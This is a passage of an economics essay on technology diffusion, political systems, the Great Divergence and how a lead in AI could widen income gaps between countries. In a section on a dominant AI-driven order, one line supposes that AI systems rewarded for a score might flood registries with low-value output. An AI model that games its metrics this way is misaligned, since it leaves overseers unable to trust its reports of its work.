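When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of how late technologies arrived and how much they were used into a model of economic growth, the income gap between Western and other countries in the model grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low use explains it in the twentieth. A country can therefore receive every major invention within a few years and still fall behind. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. Possible reasons include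 poor roads, scarce credit and interest groups that get the government to limit a technology.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, argues that the gap in use has begun to close. Its evidence comes from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, in which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo add solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network to the earlier data. They estimate that developing economies use 4G networks 35 per cent more intensively than advanced economies do, but this figure counts everyone who lives within range of a network, including people without phones. They also estimate that developing economies still use mobile phones and the internet only about 43 or 44 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do, so it is too early to conclude that the long divergence has reversed.

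### Advantages older than any modern government

Some of today's differences may go back a long way. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded which technologies people had in the territories of more than 100 modern countries. For 1000 BC and the start of the Christian era, they looked for 12 basic technologies, such as writing, wheeled vehicles and iron. For 1500, before European colonization, they looked for 24, including paper, firearms and the magnetic compass. They scored five sectors from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. If several peoples lived within a modern country's borders, the researchers used the most advanced one.

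| Region | 1000 BC | AD 0 | 1500 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The last column measures how far each region trails the United States in its use of ten modern technologies, so it cannot be compared with the others.

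Technology in 1500 predicts both income and technology today, even among countries on the same continent. The link is stronger when populations are traced to where their ancestors lived, so that most Australians, for example, count as descendants of Europeans. Technology in 1000 BC predicts technology in 1500 but is not a reliable guide to the present.

Lasting advantages, such as good government or a favourable climate, might have helped a country in both periods. To test this, Comin, Easterly and Gong removed each country's average level of technology and looked at individual sectors. A country that had been unusually strong in one sector still tended to be strong in it later. This suggests that old techniques make related new ones easier to adopt, as medieval clockmaking helped people build precise factory machines.

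The advantage does not last forever. *Another, Simpler Look* examines economic complexity, income and city size in eight to eleven regions over up to ten thousand years, and finds that the regions' rankings stay fairly stable only for limited periods. The rankings also shift in the table, where Western Europe starts well behind China and the Middle East but is ahead of both by 1500.

No country in 1500 was a democracy in the modern sense. A study that compares democracies with autocracies today may therefore attribute to democracy a technological advantage that predates it by centuries.

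### Whether democracy speeds up adoption

The political system can't explain most of the variation in adoption lags. Fink and colleagues calculate that differences between technologies account for 58 per cent of it when considered alone, and differences between countries for 28 per cent. A country's lasting features, including its income, geography and type of government, can therefore explain at most 28 per cent together. A political system might still affect how much people use a technology once it arrives, or matter a great deal for a few technologies.

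One reason to expect political systems to affect how technology spreads is the political replacement effect, which gives insecure rulers a motive to block new technology. Another is lobbying by people who profit from an existing technology. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Comin and Hobijn devised a way to detect such lobbying. A new technology with a close predecessor threatens those who profit from the older one, as the telephone threatened telegraph companies, whereas a technology that replaces nothing threatens few people. If lobbies matter, institutions that make protection easier to obtain should slow technologies with close predecessors much more than those without.

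Comin and Hobijn found this pattern in data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. The comparison is persuasive because poverty or bad schools should slow the spread of both kinds of technology. But most of the 23 countries were leading industrial economies, so the study is better evidence about how institutions differ among rich countries than about the poorest dictatorships.

Helen Milner's *The Digital Divide* (2006) tests whether regime type affected the spread of the internet, using data from about 190 countries between 1991 and 2001. She argues that groups who expect to lose from the internet use political institutions to obstruct it, and that this is easier in autocracies. Democracies had more internet use even after she controlled for income and other economic and social differences.

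Autocrats have most reason to fear technologies like the internet, which help people exchange news and organize. Milner's result therefore may not apply to tractors or vaccines, and it may no longer hold even for the internet. China now has more than a billion internet users, and its government censors what they can read. A government can permit the profitable uses of a technology and forbid the rest, as the Ottoman sultan does in Coşgel's model.

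Democracies hold far more patents than autocracies, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought that free criticism helps knowledge grow. *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether democracy increases invention, using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. The study compared changes in patenting in countries that became democratic with changes over the same years in countries that did not. It found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them or how original they were.

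The study uses each country partly as its own control, which makes it better evidence than a simple comparison of rich democracies with poor autocracies. Patents are a poor record of invention in countries where few people apply for them, but the study still gives good reason to doubt that elections quickly increase invention. It can't rule out a slow effect, because a new democracy might need a generation to train more scientists.

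The effects of political systems on the spread of technology are hard to separate from those of income, education and trade. Rich countries can afford more technology and are also more likely to be democracies. Educated people find new tools easier to use and may demand more say in government. Trade brings in both machines and political ideas. Causation could also run the other way, since technology can make a country richer, and wealth may then help democracy survive.

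Statistical controls only partly isolate democracy's effect on the spread of technology. If a democratic government builds more schools and the pupils later use more computers, a researcher who compares only countries with equal schooling will miss this benefit of democracy. But a researcher who ignores schooling may credit democracy with the effect of schools that an earlier monarchy built.

### Soviet growth and its slowdown

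The Soviet Union shows what an autocracy can do and where it may struggle. It industrialized a largely rural country within a few decades by investing heavily and moving peasants into factories, and in 1957 it launched the first artificial satellite. But its growth slowed for most of the period after 1950.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, find that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They show that a constant rate of productivity growth and a falling return on new machines can account for the slowdown, so it does not prove that Soviet technology stopped improving.

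Japan and South Korea also relied heavily on investment, without the same decline. In this account, the difference is that replacing workers with machines was unusually hard in Soviet industry. Suppose capital and labour each start with half of national income, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.4. The first doubling of capital per worker raises output per worker by 30 per cent, the second by 13 per cent and the third by 5 per cent. If the elasticity were 1, every doubling would add 41 per cent.

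An economist who assumed an elasticity of 1 would conclude from the same Soviet record that productivity growth had fallen, so the cause of the slowdown is uncertain. Either way, a planned economy could keep adding machines for decades and get less and less from them. CoCom's export controls may have made matters worse, but they do not explain why Soviet offices left photocopiers unused.

### Facial recognition in China

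An autocracy may do better with a technology that helps it stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combines records of protests across China with government contracts and data on the companies that make facial recognition software. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

Protests and police software purchases might rise together for other reasons, such as a city's growth. To isolate the effect of protests, the researchers therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little other effect on police spending on software.

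The contracts seem to have helped the suppliers innovate. Companies that won them then developed more new software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. One likely reason is that police work gave them very large collections of images to train their systems on. The researchers found no evidence that these gains came at the expense of companies without contracts.

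This is a clear exception to the idea that autocrats fear innovation, but it concerns one industry in one country, and the government wanted what that industry made. The same government would have no such reason to support software that hid protesters' messages. The result also depends on a continuing threat, since an order that never faced unrest would have less reason to buy better surveillance and might let the technology stagnate.

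### Inventing, copying and spreading

Much of the disagreement about political systems comes from treating three abilities as one: inventing new things, building on what others have invented, and getting a technology into ordinary use. The Soviet Union could design a satellite and obtain foreign machine tools through spies, but it was poor at spreading civilian technology through its economy.

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* uses patents to compare how quickly inventors build on breakthroughs, which it defines as new combinations of existing technical knowledge. Within five years, inventors in the United States reuse 70 per cent of Chinese breakthroughs, while inventors in China reuse less than 5 per cent of American ones. Research capacity seems to explain these differences better than political system does. India is a democracy, but its inventors take an average of 11 years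 to build on an Indian breakthrough, while Americans take three.

China is also becoming better at absorbing foreign science, despite political control at home. Its patents cited 2.5 per cent of American scientific papers published between 1985 and 1995, and 8.8 per cent of those published between 2016 and 2022. By WIPO's measure, China now draws more on foreign science than Japan does.

### AI use by country

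Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has almost no adoption lag. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The telegraph and the car each took around four decades to spread that far. Almost all the difference between countries in AI adoption is in how many people use it and how much they do with it.

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular estimates of generative AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices, operating systems and internet access. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026), a person counts as a user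 only after 90 minutes of use in a month. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people use Microsoft's products.

By the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used generative AI (EFE, *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar*, 2026). The table combines EFE's figures for the two leading countries with others from the same edition of the Microsoft report, taken from Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

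| Country | Working-age people who use generative AI | Political system |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Hereditary rulers |
| Singapore | 64.3% | Elections, with one party in power since 1959 |
| Ireland | 49.9% | Democracy |
| South Korea | 40.6% | Democracy |
| United States | 33.0% | Democracy |
| Japan | 24.7% | Democracy |
| Thailand | 13.4% | Elections, with repeated military coups |

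Two rich countries without full democracy lead the list. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* puts Qatar, another rich autocratic monarchy, tenth in the previous quarter at 41.8 per cent. Income fits the wider pattern better than political system does. In *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), Misra, Wang and colleagues, who developed Microsoft's measure, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies.

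Anthropic's *Uneven Geographic and Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) compares how much countries use its chatbot, Claude. It divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. Singapore scored 4.6. The paper also found that countries with 1 per cent more income per head used Claude about 0.7 per cent more. At that rate, a country three times as rich as another would use Claude about 2.2 times as much, even if political systems made no difference. The figures leave out two of the most important autocracies, China and Russia, because Anthropic does not offer Claude there.

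A test of whether regime type affects AI use would have to compare democracies and autocracies with similar incomes, schooling and trade, and neither company's figures do this. They do show that a rich autocracy can have very high AI use. Income is far from a complete explanation, since Ireland's rate is twice Japan's and the United States ranks only 21st. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that introducing AI across a large workforce is harder than in a small, centralized and highly digital economy such as Singapore. Language also matters, and part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia followed improvements in how well models handle Asian languages, which resembles the effect of translated technical books in Meiji Japan.

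The gap in generative AI use between rich and poor regions hardly changed in relative terms between the first and second quarters of 2026. In the first quarter, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used generative AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South. In the second quarter, the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent. The northern rate was about 1.8 times the southern one in both quarters, although press reports described a widening divide because the difference grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. Two quarters are too short to show a trend, and a count of users does not measure the difference between a student who asks for help with an essay and a company that runs its factory with AI.

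Using AI widely is also different from being able to make it. Microsoft reported that in late 2025 the United States led in building both frontier models and the infrastructure to run them, but ranked 24th in the share of people using AI. The United Arab Emirates had more than twice the American rate of use but relied heavily on American chips. If it lost its supply of chips and foreign models, its past rate of use would be a poor guide to how much AI it could keep running.

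## Political unity, rivalry and the Great Divergence

Western incomes were already almost twice non-Western incomes in 1820, when Comin and Mestieri's figures begin. Historians call the opening of that gap the Great Divergence. Western Europe, and later its settler colonies in North America and Australasia, became much richer and more powerful than China, India and the Ottoman Empire, which had been among the most advanced societies in the world. The divergence is the main precedent for one civilization pulling away from the others.

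The societies that fell behind mostly stagnated in relative rather than absolute terms. Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, points out that economies that trailed the West in the nineteenth century have since improved dramatically, though the gap is as wide as ever. Some did stop improving for a time, as northern India seems to have done in the first half of that century.

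Historians disagree about when the divergence began. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* (2000) popularized the term, argues that the Yangtze Delta, China's richest region, kept pace with England until about 1800. Stephen Broadberry and Runzhuo Zhai put the start at around 1700. The answer depends heavily on the measure used. According to Broadberry, English wages by 1600 were three times those of the Yangtze Delta in silver, but only 15 per cent higher in the wheat they could buy. A late date suggests a fairly sudden cause, such as the use of coal, while an early one leaves more room for slow causes, such as the growth of science or the division of Europe into many states.

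### Why rivalry might encourage invention

Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, traces the idea that political division helps learning to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume wrote in 1742 that a prevailing opinion spreads less easily among neighbouring states, because some state usually resists it. Kant argued in 1784 that no state could neglect its development without losing power to the others. The economic historian Eric Jones later called Europe's arrangement "the States system". Freethought Blogs' *How Europe became wealthy* (2020) quotes Mokyr's explanation that this system made rulers compete for the best scholars and artisans.

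In 1666, for example, Louis XIV of France and John II Casimir of Poland both offered well-paid posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani. The Grand Duke of Tuscany responded by making him court mathematician. Rulers wanted scholars for prestige and as doctors, tutors and advisers on gunnery.

A thinker who could find another patron was harder to silence. In Raj Persaud's *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr says that the authorities persecuted many of the most original people, but resistance to new ideas eventually failed because people and books could move to more liberal places. If each ruler has a 90 per cent chance of suppressing an idea, it survives 10 per cent of the time under a single ruler. With ten rulers who decide independently, the chance that at least one tolerates it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The advantage disappears if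 all ten obey the same church or copy one another's bans.

European states fought almost constantly, so a ruler who turned down a better cannon risked facing it in the next war. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, adds that rivalry forced rulers, nobles and commoners to cooperate, since a state that couldn't raise taxes and recruits might disappear. Poland-Lithuania lost its capacity for cooperation, and its neighbours partitioned it in the eighteenth century. Turchin thinks states may have copied successful rivals more often than they eliminated weak ones.

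But division can also leave each author or inventor with a small market. Mokyr argues on VoxEU that Europe avoided this because its scholars shared Latin and a classical education, so a book on astronomy could find readers across the continent. They also belonged to the Republic of Letters, a network of correspondents that gave credit to whoever announced a discovery first, which discouraged them from keeping discoveries secret.

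In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel takes the argument furthest. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. He examines seven later occasions when a comparable empire might have formed, from the Byzantine reconquests of the sixth century to the wars of Napoleon, and concludes that small changes in events were unlikely to have produced one. He argues that the lasting absence of such an empire was the most important precondition for modern growth, and that every leading explanation of the Great Divergence depends on it.

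Scheidel's argument is hard to test. Britain would have had coal under any government, so he has to assume that an empire would have made less use of it. Turchin broadly agrees with him but thinks that arguments about what might have happened need explicit mathematical models.

### Simulating a divided Europe and a united China

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, built a model of this kind to explain why China tended to unite and Europe did not. They covered the world's land with 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, which is about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs to AD 1500 in steps of five years. Fertile hexagons get into border conflicts more often. When state *i* fights state *j*, it wins with probability

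*Y*ᵢ ÷ [(*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ) × (1 + *x*)],

where *Y* is the total productivity of a state's farmland and *x* measures how much rough ground, heat or cold obstructs conquest.

If the stronger state has a productivity of 60 and the weaker one 40, the stronger state wins 60 per cent of the time on easy terrain, where *x* is 0, and loses 40 per cent. On difficult terrain, where *x* is 2, it wins 20 per cent of the time and loses 13 per cent, and in the remaining two-thirds of cases neither side gains anything. The winner takes only the disputed hexagon. Border hexagons can also break away, especially from states with long frontiers.

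The researchers ran the simulation 30 times. To measure unity, they squared each state's share of a region's land and added the squares, so one state scores 1 and five equal states score 0.2. In the simulation, China passed 0.5 in about AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, when Europe was still at about 0.2. The researchers then changed the simulated land to see what caused the difference.

| Land in the simulation | Result |
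|---|---|
| Real obstacles, real differences in fertility | China unites, Europe stays divided |
| Real obstacles, equal fertility everywhere | Almost the same |
| No obstacles, real differences in fertility | China unites first, Europe a few centuries later |
| No obstacles, equal fertility everywhere | Both unite at a similar pace |

The location of rough ground, rather than the amount, can explain why China was politically unified more often than Europe. China is more mountainous, but its north has a large, fertile plain close to several others, and a state that controlled that plain could usually overwhelm the rest of the country. Europe's best farmland is more scattered, and mountains and seas separate many of its regions.

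Turchin prefers a different geographical explanation. Horse archers from the Eurasian steppe threatened northern China and pushed its people to form large states, while Western Europe was too far away to face the same pressure. He objected that in a 2020 draft of the simulations, only one of 49 unifications of China began near Xi'an, historically the most common starting point. The published version includes an extension that adds the steppe and the region's easily worked soils, and in it some unifications start in the north-west. This partly answers his objection but also suggests that he was right about the steppe.

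The simulations provide no direct evidence about invention, because they contain no inventors, leave out improvements in weapons, and end in 1500, which by most accounts was before Europe pulled ahead. They do help address the concern that prosperity caused Europe's division rather than resulting from it, since the simulated Europe stays divided without any economic growth. Even so, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues acknowledge that wealth helped small states such as Venice survive.

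### Coal, wages and culture

Pomeranz explains the divergence without giving political division a central place. He argues that England and the Yangtze Delta were both running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its industries and because the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber, much of it produced by enslaved people. China also had plenty of coal, but most of it was far from the Delta.

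Mokyr rejects accounts that attribute Europe's growth to plunder. He argues that conquest destroys more than it yields, and that Europeans could conquer so widely only because they already had better ships and weapons. This objection is stronger against historians who treat empire as the main cause of growth than against Pomeranz. His argument requires only that imports relieved a shortage of land, however much the people who produced them suffered. But he still has to explain how the steam engine came to be invented.

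The historian Mark Elvin (1973) argued that China's technology stagnated because of its earlier success. In what he called a high-level equilibrium trap, Chinese farmers had pushed traditional methods close to their limit, and population growth absorbed almost everything they gained. Labour was cheap, materials were expensive, and merchants could use the country's excellent waterways to relieve local shortages, so few people had much reason to build labour-saving machines, even if they knew how.

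The economic historian Robert Allen makes the matching argument for Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap. Broadberry's silver wages can illustrate both accounts. If a worker cost 1 unit of silver a year in the Yangtze Delta and 3 in England, a machine that replaced one worker and cost 2 units a year to run would save an English employer 1 unit and lose a Chinese employer 1 unit. Cheap coal would increase the English saving. Similarly, a pre-AI society that could buy very cheap goods from an AI economy might have little reason to develop its own machines, at least until the supply stopped.

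High wages can explain why people wanted a machine, but not how they came to understand it. Mokyr stresses that nobody could have developed an electric generator without the right physics. In his account, the crucial change was cultural. Many societies, including medieval Europe, believed that the ancients had been wiser than the living. Then voyages and telescopes revealed errors in Aristotle and Ptolemy, and by the late seventeenth century the Royal Society in London had adopted the motto "on nobody's word".

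Mokyr argues that this attitude spread partly because divided rulers could not suppress it, so culture and rivalry are parts of the same explanation. Coal could also be part of that explanation. A competitive Europe might have produced the science, and high wages and coal might explain why Britain was the first to build an industrial economy with it. This combination seems more plausible than any single cause, but it makes rivalry's contribution very difficult to measure.

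### An inventive empire and uninventive divisions

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is evidence against the idea that political unity stifles invention. One government ruled most of China proper until 1127, and by about 1100 the country had perhaps the world's most advanced economy, after great improvements in rice farming, water transport and finance. Under the Song, the Chinese also printed with movable type, used the compass at sea and developed gunpowder weapons.

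Defenders of the rivalry argument can reply that the Song had dangerous neighbours. The Khitan and Tangut states threatened its northern borders, and in 1127 the Jurchen conquered the north. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count the dynasty's remaining century and a half as a period of division. Turchin cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that Chinese gunpowder weapons developed rapidly in divided periods and stopped developing under unified regimes.

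This reply works well for weapons, but it is less convincing for rice and movable type, which contributed little to defence against cavalry. It also risks making the argument impossible to disprove, because if any empire with a hostile neighbour counts as divided, hardly any empire was ever united. The cause of the decline that followed is also unclear, because invasions, floods and epidemics did great damage in the north, and any of them could have held back technology. The simplest conclusion is that a very large state can be inventive for more than a century, especially if it has enemies. Every state of that size in history has had outside rivals.

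Publishers Weekly's *How Progress Ends* mentions cast iron and printing as achievements of a centralized China. Cast iron is a poor example and printing a better one, since Chinese smiths were making cast iron by about the fifth century BC, when several states were fighting for control of the country.

Division alone did not produce an industrial revolution either. Southeast Asia was more fragmented than Europe, in history and in the simulations, and southern India also resisted lasting unification. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it pulled ahead, and in the year 1000 the Middle East was more advanced. Silver wages in Central and Eastern Europe did not overtake those in the richest parts of Asia until about 1800.

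One possible reason is the size of the states. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues find that Europe's geography tends to produce several medium-sized states, which might have been better able to pay for armies and academies than the small, fragile states of Southeast Asia. Another possible reason, based on Mokyr's emphasis on a common market for ideas, is that a divided region gains little from having many patrons if its scholars do not read one another. But Sanskrit and Persian gave educated people across much of India a common language, so sharing one was evidently not enough.

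### Exploring and scaling up

The Oxford Internet Institute's *How Progress Ends*, a summary of a 2025 book by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, argues that exploring new technologies and scaling up ones that already work call for different institutions. Decentralized societies are good at exploring because many people can try different things, while bureaucracies are good at scaling up. A country stagnates when its institutions suit one task and its economy has come to depend on the other.

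Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that close coordination between companies helped Japan improve its production processes but became a handicap when the most important inventions moved to software. Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japan's research spending went on improving processes. In the United States, the government had forced IBM to sell its software separately and had broken up the telephone company AT&T, which gave new firms room to experiment.

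Frey also cites the Soviet Union, whose planners ran a microelectronics centre at Zelenograd but could not match Silicon Valley. This case complicates the argument that rivalry between states drives innovation. The Soviet government had a powerful foreign enemy and strong military reasons to keep up, but this pressure did not make up for the lack of domestic competition. Silicon Valley also outperformed Route 128, a more hierarchical cluster of technology firms near Boston. Both were in the United States, so differences in how firms compete and share knowledge can matter even within one country.

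His evidence about AI is less secure. He argued that scale alone was not enough because language models had grown 10,000-fold and still scored only about 5 per cent on a reasoning test called ARC, while leaner methods had passed 20 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5 per cent for that model on the test's first version. Developers had changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so the result is compatible with his view that exploration matters. But the test is no longer evidence that large models have reached their limit.

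### Competition within a single AI-driven order

A dominant order could run many competing lines of research even if inventors had no refuge outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself, which would be one way to do this. Using AIs as researchers could also make it cheap. If 20 teams try independent approaches to a problem, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

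If all 20 teams are copies of one AI system, they may share its blind spots, and the chance could be much closer to 5 per cent. Frey says that a language model trained on the writings of 1633 would reproduce the view that the Sun goes round the Earth. Even if the order used specialized systems instead, it would have to let some of them work on ideas that the rest rated as wrong.

An order that let its laboratories compete would still have only one authority deciding which results anyone could use. In the earlier example, an unwelcome idea had a 65 per cent chance of surviving under ten independent rulers. With ten laboratories under one ruler, its chance would be 10 per cent, the same as with a single laboratory, if the ruler's decision bound them all. Competition inside the order could therefore speed up research that the rulers wanted, such as new materials or medicines, without protecting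 research they feared.

The order could still test whether an engine worked, but no neighbour would show it the value of a line of research it had abandoned. Internal rewards might not help much. Frey reports that Chinese officials with patent targets flooded the registries with low-value filings, and AI systems competing for a similar score might do the same.

Competing groups also need some independence from whoever judges them. American entrepreneurs had courts, private investors and the freedom to leave an employer. A dominant order might hesitate to let research groups control their own money and computers, because a group with enough of both could become a rival.

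If an order governed several pre-AI societies and left the borders between them open, a ruler who banned a useful machine might lose engineers and taxpayers to the society next door. That risk would restore some of the pressure that local rulers would no longer feel from invaders, without the wars that accompanied it in Europe. This would work only if the order kept the borders open and the societies could read one another's technical work.

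## How a lead in AI could become a lasting gap

A leader can pull away from a follower without holding the follower back, because the same delay leaves a wider income gap when growth is faster. If both economies grow at a steady rate *g* and the follower is always *L* years behind, the leader's income is e^(*gL*) times the follower's.

| Growth rate | Gap from a one-year delay | Gap from a ten-year delay |
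|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
| 18% | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 30% | 1.35 times | 20 times |

Because the formula compounds growth continuously, ten years at 30 per cent gives a factor of 20 here, compared with almost 14 in the earlier calculation, which compounded growth once a year. If growth rises from 2 to 30 per cent, the follower would have to cut its delay from ten years to about eight months to keep the gap at 1.2 times.

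If one economy follows another with a fixed delay, the gap between them widens only while growth is speeding up. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares them to cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. The distance between the cyclists grows when the first reaches a downhill stretch, even if both are pedalling equally hard, and stops growing once both are on the same slope.

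Income is only a rough measure of a country's technology, since a country can get rich by selling oil. But growth models are mostly about income, and the size of an economy affects how much research and machinery it can pay for.

### Poor countries that adopt AI late

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, applies this reasoning to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the mathematics. It treats an economy as a list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Firms give a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker, so machines take over more tasks as they get cheaper. In the central scenario, this raises growth in the richest economies from 2 to 18 per cent a year over 15 years, and poorer countries get the same boost ten years later.

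One cause of the delay is that machines save less money where wages are low, as in Allen's account of industrial Britain. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run might save an employer $15,000 in Seattle but lose one $48,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. Firms in poor countries also pay more to borrow, and they may lack reliable electricity or engineers. The length of the delay in years is

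*D* = *h* × log₂ *R*,

where *h* is the time machines take to halve in cost and *R* is how many times less favourable the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. If *R* is 10 and costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years.

The eventual gap is e^(boost × delay), which is e^(0.16 × 10), or about 5 times. It compares a late adopter with the same country had it adopted AI at once, so it comes on top of any gap that existed before. For a country that starts with an average income of $4,200 and would grow by 2.5 per cent a year without AI, Latham-Proença's equations imply roughly these incomes after 25 years:

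| When the AI boost arrives | Average income |
|---|---|
| Never | $7,800 |
| Ten years late | $22,000 |
| At once | $108,000 |

The late adopter's income is a fifth of what it could have been, but it is five times today's level and much higher than it would have been if nobody had invented the technology.

In the model, the gap stops widening in year 25 but never closes. According to Coefficient Giving, the late adopter would catch up if the boost proved temporary, because it would still be growing fast after the leader had slowed. It might also catch up if later growth came mostly from ideas, which a poor country can copy, rather than from machines, which it has to buy. If growth at the frontier kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening.

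It is optimistic to assume that poor countries will complete the same transition. Under the model's settings, an economy that automated only half of the tasks people do now would eventually grow at 7.7 per cent a year. If the leader automated everything and grew at 18 per cent, the ratio of its income to the other economy's would rise by a factor of 2.8 every decade, without limit. Comin and Mestieri's history of earlier inventions gives some reason to worry about this, because poor countries adopted new machines with shorter and shorter delays but still used them much less than rich countries did.

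The size of the gap also depends on the 18 per cent figure. Latham-Proença took it from a numerical example by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and does not offer it as a forecast. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Korinek, concludes that fully automating production, so that machines could build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

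The effects could be much smaller, at least at first. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the years to 2030, and in the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. A country that received a half-point boost ten years late would be only about 5 per cent poorer than if it had received it at once.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

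Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. People usually imagine a military lead. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

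Davidson argues that labour limits growth today, because a country can turn extra output into factories quite quickly but can't turn it into workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could do both, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then accelerate as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

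He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the pace. An economy on this path grows at a rate of *k* times its current output. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger country's output | Its growth rate | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 1 | 2 |
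| 10 | 3.3 | 7% | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 20% | 1.67 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 100% | 1.92 | 26 |

If both countries had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. Here the smaller country does nothing wrong and nearly doubles its output in 24 years, but still becomes economically insignificant beside its neighbour. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 25, so it must stop being accurate before then.

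The equation assumes that countries don't trade. In practice, countries that trade can grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need more than half of the world's output.

Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would go from a quarter to 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

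Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for some essential goods. Making advanced chips, for instance, requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that would be extremely hard to replace. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would be unchanged, and if its output then doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months. The leader could also avoid the fall by reducing its dependence gradually.

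This reply works only if both sides lose a similar proportion of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses half of its own. Each side then produces 20 per cent of the old world total, so the leader no longer has a majority. Whoever controls the scarcest machines could make the split even less favourable to the leader.

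### Copying and the effort to prevent it

Davidson has the most trouble answering the objection that followers can copy the leader. They can imitate technology that the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. AI may be no easier to protect from copying. He points out that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of how the model improved with more computing time made similar systems much easier to build. Outsiders can also train their own models on the outputs of any AI they can rent, and take apart robots they buy to learn how they work.

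Trade would spread the technology too. An American company with very capable AI would still need factories and workers, most of which are abroad. Its AI might teach workers in Germany to turn an existing car plant into a robot factory. If several AI companies competed for the business, the plant's owners could keep much of the profit. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

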